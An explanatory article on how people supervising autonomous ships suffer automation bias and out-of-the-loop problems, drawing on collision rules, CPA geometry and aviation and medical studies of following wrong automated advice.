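# Decision Bias and Out-of-the-Loop Problems in the Supervision of Autonomous Ships

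## What people do when a ship steers itself

An autonomous ship, officially called a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can do some or all of its navigation without human action. An officer on the bridge, or an operator in a remote operations centre (a control room away from the ship), still watches what the software does and can overrule it or take over. Watching software navigate is a different job from navigating, and people make different kinds of mistakes when they do it.

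On one such watch, the radar screen shows the supervised ship at the centre and a motor vessel approaching from nearly dead ahead. The other vessel is red because the two ships are going to pass too close. A line traces the track that the software plans for the next eighteen minutes, and the letters GW mean that it plans to give way. It is about to turn the ship 12 degrees to starboard (right). A third ship, in orange, also matters for the manoeuvre. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, presents this screen design for people who supervise collision-avoidance software. The supervisor has a few minutes to judge whether the red ship is really on a collision course, whether giving way is correct, and whether a 12-degree turn is enough and there is room for it. The supervisor should do nothing if the plan is sound,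 but otherwise has to take over while a turn can still help.

### Who gives way, and how close is too close

The answers depend partly on the collision regulations (COLREGs), the international rules on which ship must give way and how. When two motor vessels in sight of each other risk colliding, the rules usually make one the give-way ship, which must keep clear, and the other the stand-on ship, which must hold its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. An overtaking ship gives way. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side gives way. When they meet head-on, neither is the stand-on ship, and both turn to starboard so that they pass left side to left side. A stand-on ship may act once the other is plainly failing to keep clear, and must act once the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other,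 neither is the stand-on ship and both must keep clear.

So GW is correct on this watch. Whether the turn is big enough is a matter of geometry. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that will separate two ships if both keep their present course and speed. Suppose they are six nautical miles apart on exactly opposite courses, each making 12 knots. The CPA is zero and they will meet in fifteen minutes. If one ship turns by an angle θ and the other carries on, the CPA becomes

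d × sin(θ/2),

where d is the distance between them at the moment of the turn (the formula holds for ships of equal speed). A 12-degree turn at six miles opens the CPA to about 0.6 miles. The same turn at three miles gives only 0.3, and the ships need just seven and a half minutes to close from six miles to three. Doubt is expensive here. The rules also ask for a turn large enough that the other ship will readily notice it, and a navigator might well argue that 12 degrees is too timid.

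### From autopilot to remote control

Most of the equipment behind such a screen is also found on ordinary ships. An autopilot holds a heading or follows a track. Radar measures the distance and bearing of other ships, and a plotting function calculates their closest point of approach (CPA) from successive measurements. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts each ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The electronic chart system (ECDIS) shows the ship's own position among the shoals and buoys. On a conventional bridge, a navigator reads all of these, decides what to do and changes course. Collision-avoidance software takes in the same data, classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking, chooses a manoeuvre and sends it to the steering.

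Remote control adds a communication link. In the arrangement described in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, the ship sends sensor data ashore by satellite, or near the coast by VHF radio, AIS or 5G. The shore centre analyses the situation, makes the decisions and sends commands back. The link can fail for reasons that simulator designers are unlikely to anticipate. On Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed Norwegian survey vessel, seagulls nested on the satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection, according to the ship's builder, Kongsberg Maritime.

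"The ship steers itself" can therefore mean many things, depending on which part of the work the machine does. To describe this, most of the field still uses the model from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the head-on meeting, the radar picks up an echo (gathering), a computer works out the CPA and recognises a head-on encounter (analysing), something or someone chooses 12 degrees to starboard (deciding), and the rudder moves (acting).

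Each stage has its own level of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does, from offering information to deciding and acting alone. A radar plotter does a lot of analysis but makes no decisions. An autopilot carries out a decision that a person has already made. On the watch described above, the machine performs all four stages, and the supervisor takes no part in them but can interrupt. The MASS Code, a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships, defines "control action" by the same four stages. The code is part of the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

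Automating a stage also changes the work left to people. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

### Situation awareness

A supervisor needs situation awareness before deciding whether to step in. The American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The definition in the MASS Code follows these levels closely.

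The red ship illustrates all three levels. Perception is seeing that its bearing stays the same while its distance shrinks. Understanding is knowing that this means the ships are on course to collide, and that in a head-on meeting both should turn to starboard. Projection is working out that after the turn the red ship will pass to port at about 0.6 miles, and where the orange ship will be by then. A supervisor can manage the first two levels and miss the third. For example, they may spot the red ship in good time and read the rules correctly, but not see that the turn will bring their ship too near the orange one.

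A navigator who is steering gains most of their situation awareness along the way, since it is hard to choose a turn without it. A supervisor can watch the same encounter with much less, and nobody will notice if the software works properly. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that plans for remote centres assume operators can gain and keep adequate situation awareness from the information that reaches them. That is a large assumption, because operators ashore can't feel the ship roll or look out of its windows.

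### The four degrees of autonomy

Between 2018 and 2022 IMO went through its treaties to find out which of them would obstruct autonomous ships. For that exercise it drew up four degrees of autonomy, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* page sets out:

- Degree one: a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it, and are ready to take over whatever runs unsupervised.
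- Degree two: a ship that people control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take control.
- Degree three: a ship that people control from another location, with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

IMO's degrees of autonomy are widely used in writing about autonomous ships, but they are a poor measure because they mix where the people are with who decides. A ship whose software chooses its own turns seems to fit degree four. If an officer on the bridge can cancel the turn, the ship seems closer to degree one, and if that officer is ashore, it seems closer to degree three. However, IMO's wording for degree three has people controlling the ship, while Xiang and colleagues describe operators at that degree who monitor the ship and intervene when necessary. A person can fail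 at controlling a ship in different ways than at monitoring one.

Crossley (2026), writing for the ship insurer West in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, complained that shipowners were having to declare a "degree of autonomy" for ordinary ships, because degree one, read by itself, seems to fit any modern vessel with an integrated bridge and some alarms. IMO never meant the degrees to classify ships in service. In Crossley's view, what matters is whether the automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control. The shipping association BIMCO separates three things that the degrees combine: which systems are automated, how far people control the ship remotely, and how many crew it carries. The MASS Code calls for a more detailed description, function by function, of what is autonomous or remotely operated, who supervises it and where they are. That description is far more useful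 than a degree from one to four for judging whether a supervisor can do the job.

### The ships now sailing, and who is aboard

*Marit* is an all-electric cargo vessel designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the ship still had two people on board in July 2026, who could take control if necessary, while it waited for final approval. *Marit* and its sister ship *Therese* carry freight between Moss and Horten for the Norwegian grocery company ASKO.

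The best-known of these ships is *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship that can navigate itself or be controlled from shore. It too has people on the bridge at all times, because the law requires them. Kongsberg, the Norwegian technology group that developed the system, said the crew was five at launch and later three, and would fall to two once the technician moved ashore.

Crew jobs on these ships are moving ashore one at a time. In 2024 Kongsberg Maritime began a trial in which one chief engineer in a shore centre looked after the machinery of *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*. By the summer of 2026 three ships, evidently the same ones, were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that took part in the work. The navigator, who handles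 head-on meetings with other ships, is to move next and then the captain, so that one crew ashore can oversee several ships. The engineer's job was probably easier to move because, as Kongsberg Maritime described it, it already involved a lot of monitoring of automated systems.

Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that inspects pipelines and other equipment on the seabed, sails with no one aboard. Its owner, Reach Subsea, announced in *Reach Remote 1* (2025) that the Norwegian Maritime Authority was letting it work without a support vessel from October 2025. The vessel was fully certified in February 2026, and the company received a contract to inspect about 3,500 kilometres of pipeline, according to Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). By May a second vessel of the type was working in Australian waters. Vice-president Bjørg Mathisen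 Døving told Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

Sources disagree about what to call this vessel. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes it as "fully autonomous", while its owner calls it remotely operated. BIMCO says the autonomous ships now in service are mostly remotely controlled. The distinction matters in practice because remote operators still steer the ship. They may have a poor view and a delayed signal, but they know what the ship is doing because they gave it the commands. An operator who only watches may not know, and cargo ships are moving towards that arrangement. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, writing from the classification society ABS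 (a body that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them), sees the industry turning from the idea of fully unmanned ships towards supervised ones, but thinks it has paid too little attention to how people will supervise them.

### Bad advice and lost track

The person on this watch is at risk of two problems. Automation-induced decision bias is a shift in a person's decision towards what an automated aid recommends, including when the aid is wrong. An operator is out of the loop when they are not actively controlling a system and have lost track of what it is doing and why.

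Decision bias and out-of-the-loop problems would look quite different in the head-on meeting. Suppose the software has missed a small fishing boat to starboard. The officer has seen the boat and, without the software's advice, would have slowed down. But the screen shows a turn to starboard, marked out with measurements, and the officer lets it go ahead. The officer was awake and attentive and had the information needed to make a better decision, but the advice led the officer to accept the turn.

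Now suppose the software loses the red ship's echo and drops the turn without an alarm. The operator ashore has watched dozens of clean encounters that week and notices only when the ships are two miles apart, which at their combined speed leaves five minutes. The operator needs part of that time to find out where everything is and what the software was trying to do. By then, the ship would have to turn about three times as far to get the same passing distance. The operator's difficulty came from noticing late and having to catch up, not from bad advice.

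To handle the fishing boat correctly, an officer has to trust their own eyes over the screen, while the lost echo requires an operator who is still following the traffic when the software stops. Losing track of the traffic can also lead to decision bias, because the operator then has little to check the software's next suggestion against.

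## How wrong advice makes decisions worse than no advice

An officer who sees a fishing boat but still lets the software turn the ship toward it would have done better without the software. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder measured this kind of loss among commercial pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). The pilots flew simulated landing approaches in icing conditions, some with an aid that diagnosed the ice and was wrong three times in ten. Pilots with the aid did better than unaided pilots when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. Psychologists usually call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice "automation bias".

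### Two stalls with opposite recoveries

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the flow breaks away from its upper surface. Ice changes the wing's shape, so it stalls at a shallower angle and a higher speed than the pilot expects. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power.

The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of an aircraft, normally pushes downwards and so holds the nose up. If ice makes the tailplane stall, that push disappears and the nose drops. To recover, the pilot has to pull the control column back, raise the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for a slow landing) and, on some aircraft, reduce power. Nearly every step is the reverse of the recovery from a wing stall, which pulling back would deepen. Lowering the nose in a tailplane stall steepens a dive that has already begun, and on a landing approach there is little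 height to lose.

The symptoms do differ. Deters, Dimock and Selig, who worked on the project that produced the icing aid, describe a tailplane stall as a pitch down that the pilot did not command, while ice on the wing can make the aircraft roll. But tailplane stalls are rare and sudden. According to AOPA's *Wx Watch Tailplane Icing*, the pilot of a Piper Cherokee, a small propeller aircraft, had one after extending the flaps. The aircraft pitched down violently, and it recovered because the startled pilot let go of the flap handle, which happened to be the right response.

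Pilots had few other sources of information about icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the whole project, which included a survey of regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% said they detect and diagnose ice mainly by looking for it. They often can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, especially at night, and they have to suspect ice before they look. An aid that shows where the ice is would give them information they often lack.

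### What 27 pilots did with the advice

Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned their 27 pilots to three groups of nine. The first group had no aid. The second had a status display, which shows the state of the system or the world and leaves the operator to decide what to do. In this study, it showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. The third had a command display, which tells the operator what to do, in this case how to respond to the ice.

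Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches: eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. The researchers also varied when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on. The simulator moved and shook, so pilots could feel the buffeting that real ice produces in the airframe or the controls. A pilot shown a wrong diagnosis on the screen therefore still had physical evidence against it.

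The aid was right 70% of the time, which over 20 approaches means about six wrong diagnoses or commands for each pilot who had it. Bragg and colleagues give the share of approaches that ended in a stall:

- 30.00% without the aid
- 18.08% when the aid was accurate
- 88.89% when the aid was inaccurate

These figures do not separate the status display from the command display, but Sarter and Schroeder reported that pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the display was right and worse when it was wrong. The drop was especially large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

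One plausible reason for the difference is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do. To get from "ice on the tailplane" to a control movement, the pilot has to think about what a tailplane stall is, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving like one. A pilot given a command can act without this reasoning. When the icing is unfamiliar, the pilot also can't check the diagnosis against the memory of how a tailplane stall feels.

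### How reliable an aid has to be

The published stall rates allow a simple calculation. Call the stall rate U without the aid, R when the aid is right and W when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, a pilot who has it will stall at an average rate of

r × R + (1 − r) × W.

With r at 0.7 this comes to 0.7 × 18.08 + 0.3 × 88.89, or 39.3%. The unaided pilots stalled in 30% of approaches, so on these figures the aid did more harm than good. It breaks even when the average equals U, which happens at

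r = (W − U) / (W − R) = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) ≈ 0.83.

Right advice prevented about 12 stalls in every hundred approaches and wrong advice added about 59, so one wrong diagnosis cancelled the benefit of nearly five right ones. The aid therefore has to be right more than 83% of the time to reduce stalls overall. At 90% reliability the average stall rate would be about 25%, and at 95% about 22%.

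All of this assumes that the three rates stay the same when the reliability changes, but people would probably react differently to errors if errors were rarer. The pilots in the simulator met a wrong diagnosis every three or four approaches, so they had good reason to be suspicious. A pilot whose aid fails once in a hundred flights would probably check it less and follow more of its mistakes.

This would hardly move the break-even point, because the stall rate with wrong advice was already close to its maximum. Even if every error led to a stall, the aid would still break even at about 85% accuracy. Greater trust could also lower the break-even point, because pilots would act sooner on right advice. If the stall rate with right advice fell to 10% and nothing else changed, an aid would need to be right only 75% of the time.

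A second assumption is that errors fall evenly on easy and hard cases. Real aids tend to fail where the evidence is ambiguous, and an unaided pilot would presumably do worse than 30% there too. The 83% figure therefore describes one aid and 27 pilots in one simulator, and is not suitable for a ship's specification. The formula can still be used for ships, but a designer needs to know how often navigators get an encounter wrong without the software, with its good advice, and with its bad advice.

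### Small groups, frequent errors and urgent problems

With nine pilots in a group, one or two unusually good or bad ones can shift the result noticeably. The roughly 108 approaches with wrong advice came from only 18 people. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the gap between 30% and 89%, but it could more easily explain the gap between 30% and 18%. The break-even point depends on both gaps.

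The simulator also made the task easier for the unaided group, because 16 of the 20 approaches had ice and everyone expected it. An airline pilot may go months without meeting dangerous icing and be slow to recognise it. If the unaided stall rate in real flying were 40%, the aid would break even at 69% accuracy, and the one tested, at 70%, would be barely worth having.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded in 2001 that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, more cautiously suggested that commands may be preferable when a pilot must respond to an urgent problem immediately, even if the action is sometimes wrong. They favoured a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time.

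Their example of an urgent problem is a stall caused by icing. The urgency favors a command, but a wrong response would have very severe consequences, which favors a status display. The choice is usually easier on ships. In the head-on meeting, fifteen minutes is enough time to read a status display and think. The case for a command is stronger when only five minutes are left and the ship answers the helm slowly.

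### Why people follow wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied what people stop doing when they have an aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their experiment, in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with only the instruments. The aided group responded correctly far less often than the other group.

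Skitka and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not alert them to it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's recommendation even though training or other available evidence contradicts it. In the fishing boat example, an officer makes an error of omission by never looking to starboard because the screen shows nothing there, and an error of commission by accepting the turn after seeing the boat.

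The researchers attributed the errors partly to people with automated cues being less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information", as quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine. On this account, people read the aid's message, feel that the question is answered, and don't search further. Errors of omission can also come from being out of the loop.

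Advice can also narrow the options a person considers. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, observed this when they asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to think aloud while replanning flights around storms. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, leg by leg, while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route automatically as soon as it detected a problem, and they could also use the other tools. All three groups had the same weather data.

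In the first case a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, which stayed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six kept further north. Four sketchers worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did.

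Layton and colleagues traced the difference to what the pilots had to look at. To draw the next leg, the sketchers had to zoom in on the edge of the storm, where they could see how little room they would have if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others saw the computer's route on a map of the whole United States, where it looked fine. The route was acceptable, so looking less closely did no harm.

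Having no advice also led to some poor decisions. In the second case, four of the sketchers went south of a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than they would have on the northern route. Three of the sketchers never looked at the wind map. In the other two groups, only one pilot out of 20 failed to go north.

The third case was the most important test because the computer's suggestion was poor. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe storm cells that might have grown together. One of the sketchers chose that route, as did three of the pilots who could request routes and four of those who received one automatically. In an earlier report on the same study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan.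 The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and in groups of ten a gap that size would quite often occur by chance.

Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions still explored routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of those who sketched routes and three of those who could request them. Several in the automatic group worked out the better western route, but dropped it when they saw moderate turbulence near the end and went back to the computer's route. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western one. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected blind overreliance as an explanation.

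These pilots treated the computer's suggested route as the default. They rejected the alternative because it failed a test they never properly applied to the computer's route, which they then accepted. On the bridge, an officer might consider slowing down for the fishing boat, remember that this would bring another ship too close astern, and accept the planned turn without checking whether the turn would also take them too close to another ship. Telling supervisors to consider alternatives would not prevent this, because they would also need to compare the advice and the alternative on the same criteria.

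A third possibility is that people accept advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, the same 30% error rate as the icing aid.

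*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. All of them could see the full image, so they did not lack evidence. Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, whereas Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between their pilots' experience and performance. But those pilots were all professionals with thousands of flight hours, which left little room for a link to appear.

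The mammogram experiment found that decisions were far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. This is a weaker finding than Sarter and Schroeder's because the experiment had no unaided condition, so it can't show whether wrong suggestions are worse than none.

### Newer experiments with AI advice

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of 223 health professionals, did include that comparison. It reports that correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold), while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below what the professionals managed without help. This matches the icing result in a different profession. The diagnoses were simulated, however, so the study still provides little evidence of how often a real system would mislead its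 users.

AI usually helps people when its right and wrong advice are averaged together. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of these studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, particularly in decision-making tasks. Both findings are consistent with Sarter and Schroeder, because an aid well above its break-even point improves the average but still makes things worse in the cases it gets wrong.

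Sometimes advice barely improves even average accuracy. In a 2026 experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's standard output were 5 percentage points more accurate than a control group with no advice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 11.8, so the true effect could be zero. A list of possible diagnoses did no better, at 2.5 points. The format of the advice also mattered a great deal, which fits with the difference between status and command displays.

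*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports the experiments that most closely resemble work on a ship's bridge. The participants were psychology students working on their own computers, and the aid was scripted, not a machine-learning system. In each scenario, another ship approached on a simple chart. After 16 seconds the aid recommended turning left, turning right or not turning, and the participant then had eight seconds to stop the action and choose a manoeuvre. Participants received a score after every trial.

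In the first experiment, 72 students had an aid that was right about which way to turn in 28 of 32 cases. They followed its turn advice 72% of the time when it was right and 68% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell right advice from wrong. In the second experiment, with 56 students, the aid was right in 24 of 32 cases. They followed correct advice about 75% of the time and wrong advice about 57%.

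Yet wrong advice did little measurable harm. In the first experiment, the ships passed an average of 50.8 pixels apart on the screen when the advice was wrong and 54.5 when it was right, but that difference could easily be chance. Ignoring good advice did more harm. When students rejected a correct recommendation to turn, the average passing distance dropped from about 61 pixels to 32. The second experiment also found no significant effect of wrong advice on passing distance, but some of its figures are hard to believe. They show students passing at much safer distances when they followed wrong advice than when they rejected it, which makes no sense if the advice was wrong.

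Pharmer and colleagues had no unaided group, so they could not test whether wrong advice is worse than none. Their results provide some evidence on the assumption behind the 83%. Students followed 57% of the wrong recommendations when the aid was right three times in four, and 68% when it was right seven times in eight. In an earlier version of the task, with an aid about as reliable as the second one, the figure was 85%. The experiments also differed in other ways, but overall they suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

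People also do not adjust fully after seeing an aid fail. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, people said they trusted the system less, but their reliance on it fell by less than their trust did. One study is thin evidence, but it is a reason to observe what supervisors do with bad advice as well as asking whether they trust the system. John McGuirl and Sarter tried to help pilots adjust their reliance by displaying the icing aid's confidence.

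Difficulty also had different effects in the icing study and the two ship experiments. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots suffered most in unfamiliar conditions, while the students in the ship experiments followed the aid less on harder problems (64% of the time) than on easy ones (81%). The students saw a score after every trial, so they could learn that the aid failed only on medium and hard problems, where the researchers had placed all its errors. They also knew a simple rule, to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment they followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time, but correct advice to turn left only 61% of the time. A rule that people know well gives them a way to check the aid's advice, although here it led them to reject good advice.

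The harm bad advice does depends on how often people follow it and how much worse the recommended action is than what they would have done otherwise. The second factor probably explains most of the difference in harm between the icing study and the second ship experiment. In the icing study, the wrong response was nearly the opposite of the right one. In the ship experiment, the aid made most of its errors where left and right turns led to similar passing distances, so choosing the wrong one mattered less.

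Real encounters include both kinds. Suppose the other ship in the head-on meeting at six miles also turns 12 degrees to starboard. If the supervised ship does the same, the two will pass about 1.2 miles apart. If it holds its course, they will still pass 0.6 miles apart. But if the software recommends 12 degrees to port and the supervisor accepts, the two turns cancel out and the ships are on a collision course again.

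## Why people who only watch notice failures late

An operator can examine a bad turn before accepting it, but when the software loses the red ship's echo and silently drops its plan, the operator has to notice that something is missing. People who only watch tend to notice such failures late and recover slowly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, expects the big difficulty for remote centres to be keeping operators alert and in the loop, because so much of shipping is uneventful days on the open sea.

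### An expert system that stopped helping

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The researchers compared five levels of control:

- The participant decided without help.
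- The system made recommendations and the participant decided.
- The system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system chose and acted, and the participant had no say.

When the expert system failed and the participants had to decide for themselves, those who had worked under full automation took longer than those who had worked manually. The delay was smaller for those who had kept some part in the decisions. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness.

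Participants who had worked with automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had not, but had a poorer grasp of what they meant. A ship's supervisor in the same state could report that the red ship was four miles off on a steady bearing without realizing that the two ships were going to collide.

Researchers often measure awareness by stopping the task and asking questions. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, did this with 30 students who had to eliminate targets moving across a screen. They froze the simulation at random moments and asked what was there, what it meant and what would happen next. In the head-on meeting, researchers might stop the task and ask how far away the red ship is, which ship has to give way and where the orange ship will be in six minutes. The questions come before anything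 has gone wrong, so the answers do not depend on how well the person later copes.

Endsley and Kiris timed decisions after the automated system failed, so their experiment is evidence about recovery but not about how quickly people notice the failure.

### Three ways to lose track

Endsley and Kiris named three ways a watcher loses situation awareness: lapses of vigilance and complacency, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and changes in the feedback the watcher receives.

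Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when almost nothing happens. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even highly motivated people to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour in such conditions. That is too strong for the evidence she relied on, experiments in which Norman Mackworth had participants watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught most of them. Still, a four-hour watch is eight times as long as her limit. Bainbridge added that making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

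Complacency means checking a system too little because one trusts it. Kaber and Endsley associate it with highly reliable automation, which gives people reason to trust it. Observers find it hard to distinguish from distraction. Debra Jones and Endsley reviewed 143 incidents that aviation staff had reported to a US safety database. According to Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category.

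Gawron illustrates distraction with the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. Similarly, an operator ashore who is on the radio about one ship can miss a lost echo on another, even if they don't trust the software too much.

Passive processing differs because it can happen while the operator is looking straight at the screen. A supervisor can read "12 degrees to starboard", find it sensible and skip most of the thinking that choosing the turn would have required. The pilots who sketched their own routes around a storm had to zoom in on its edge, while most of those who received a finished route never zoomed in.

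The passivity may even spread to work that people still do themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 professional pilots perform tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks in a flight simulation. Only the targeting was automated. The pilots responded faster in the monitoring task when the computer did part of the targeting than when it did all of it, although full automation should have left them more time to monitor.

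The last mechanism is poor feedback. A helmsman can feel when the ship responds sluggishly to the wheel, but an operator ashore has to read this off a screen. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found in 1982 that controlling a simulated system by hand made people better at detecting changes in its behaviour when they later only monitored it. Porathe, drawing on a book by Endsley and Jones, regards poor feedback as the easiest of the causes to fix, since designers can improve the display.

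Watching is not always worse than controlling. Bainbridge cites two studies by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young with opposite results. People performed better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. An overloaded navigator may well follow the traffic better if the software steers.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely reason for the lower awareness in their experiment. Participants still knew the facts, and they should have missed some of those too if their attention had drifted. But this is an argument by elimination. The experiment varied how much of the deciding people did and did not separately vary how long they watched or how good their feedback was, so it can't show how much further boredom or a poor display would reduce awareness on a long night watch.

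### Noticing, understanding and acting

A late response can come from a delay in noticing the fault, working out what is wrong or acting on it. In a 2018 presentation, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley lists slowness to detect a problem separately from slowness to understand the system again and take over.

The delays add up quickly at sea. Suppose that the operator notices the lost echo when the ships are two miles apart, with five minutes left. An immediate turn of 35 degrees would still let them pass about 0.6 miles apart. But if the operator takes two minutes to work out the traffic and another minute to choose a turn and start it, the ships will be only 0.8 miles apart. The same passing distance now requires a turn of nearly 100 degrees. (The times are invented for illustration. The formula also treats the turn as instantaneous, so a real ship would do worse.)

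An alarm that sounded as soon as the echo vanished would remove most of the delay in noticing. The operator would still need two minutes to work out the traffic, but would have more time to spare at six miles than at two.

Alarms can also fail to report a fault. Porathe has sketched a display that appears when a ship needs help and shows the operator what is wrong, but he points out that it will not appear if the automation has not detected the problem. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in factories, where designers rely on alarms to monitor for rare faults and then need someone to notice when an alarm is not working. Kaber and Endsley describe how the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit in 1987 without setting the flaps and slats, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. An automatic warning should have alerted the crew but failed. The plane crashed, and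 only one person on board survived.

Understanding a situation takes longer than people tend to assume. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Besides taking in the readings, they made predictions and decided what to do next. The whole head-on meeting lasts only 15 minutes, so an operator who has to step in halfway through will be acting with much less understanding than a process operator would want.

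An operator who knows what to do may still be unable to do it, because physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how hard to correct. Bainbridge gives the example of an operator who used to move a process smoothly to a new setting but, after a long spell of monitoring, makes it swing back and forth around the target. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy handling. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they would for routine control.

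She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Autonomous ships could have the same problem, because an operator who comes ashore after twenty years on the bridge has a lot of knowledge that a successor trained only to monitor will lack.

### When a wrong answer looks right

Transparency is the degree to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. An opaque system shows little of this, which makes each of the delays worse and can prevent the operator from noticing a fault at all.

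Endsley's presentation includes four questions that an operator needs to answer before deciding how far to trust a system: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions it was programmed for, and whether its actions will meet the operator's own goals. On the watch with the red ship, suppose the screen shows only GW and a turn of 12 degrees. It would look the same whether the software had a clean radar track or had mixed up the red ship's echo with a buoy's. To spot the error, the operator has to work out what the software should be doing from its inputs, mode and limits. If these are hidden, the operator has nothing to compare the software's answer with.

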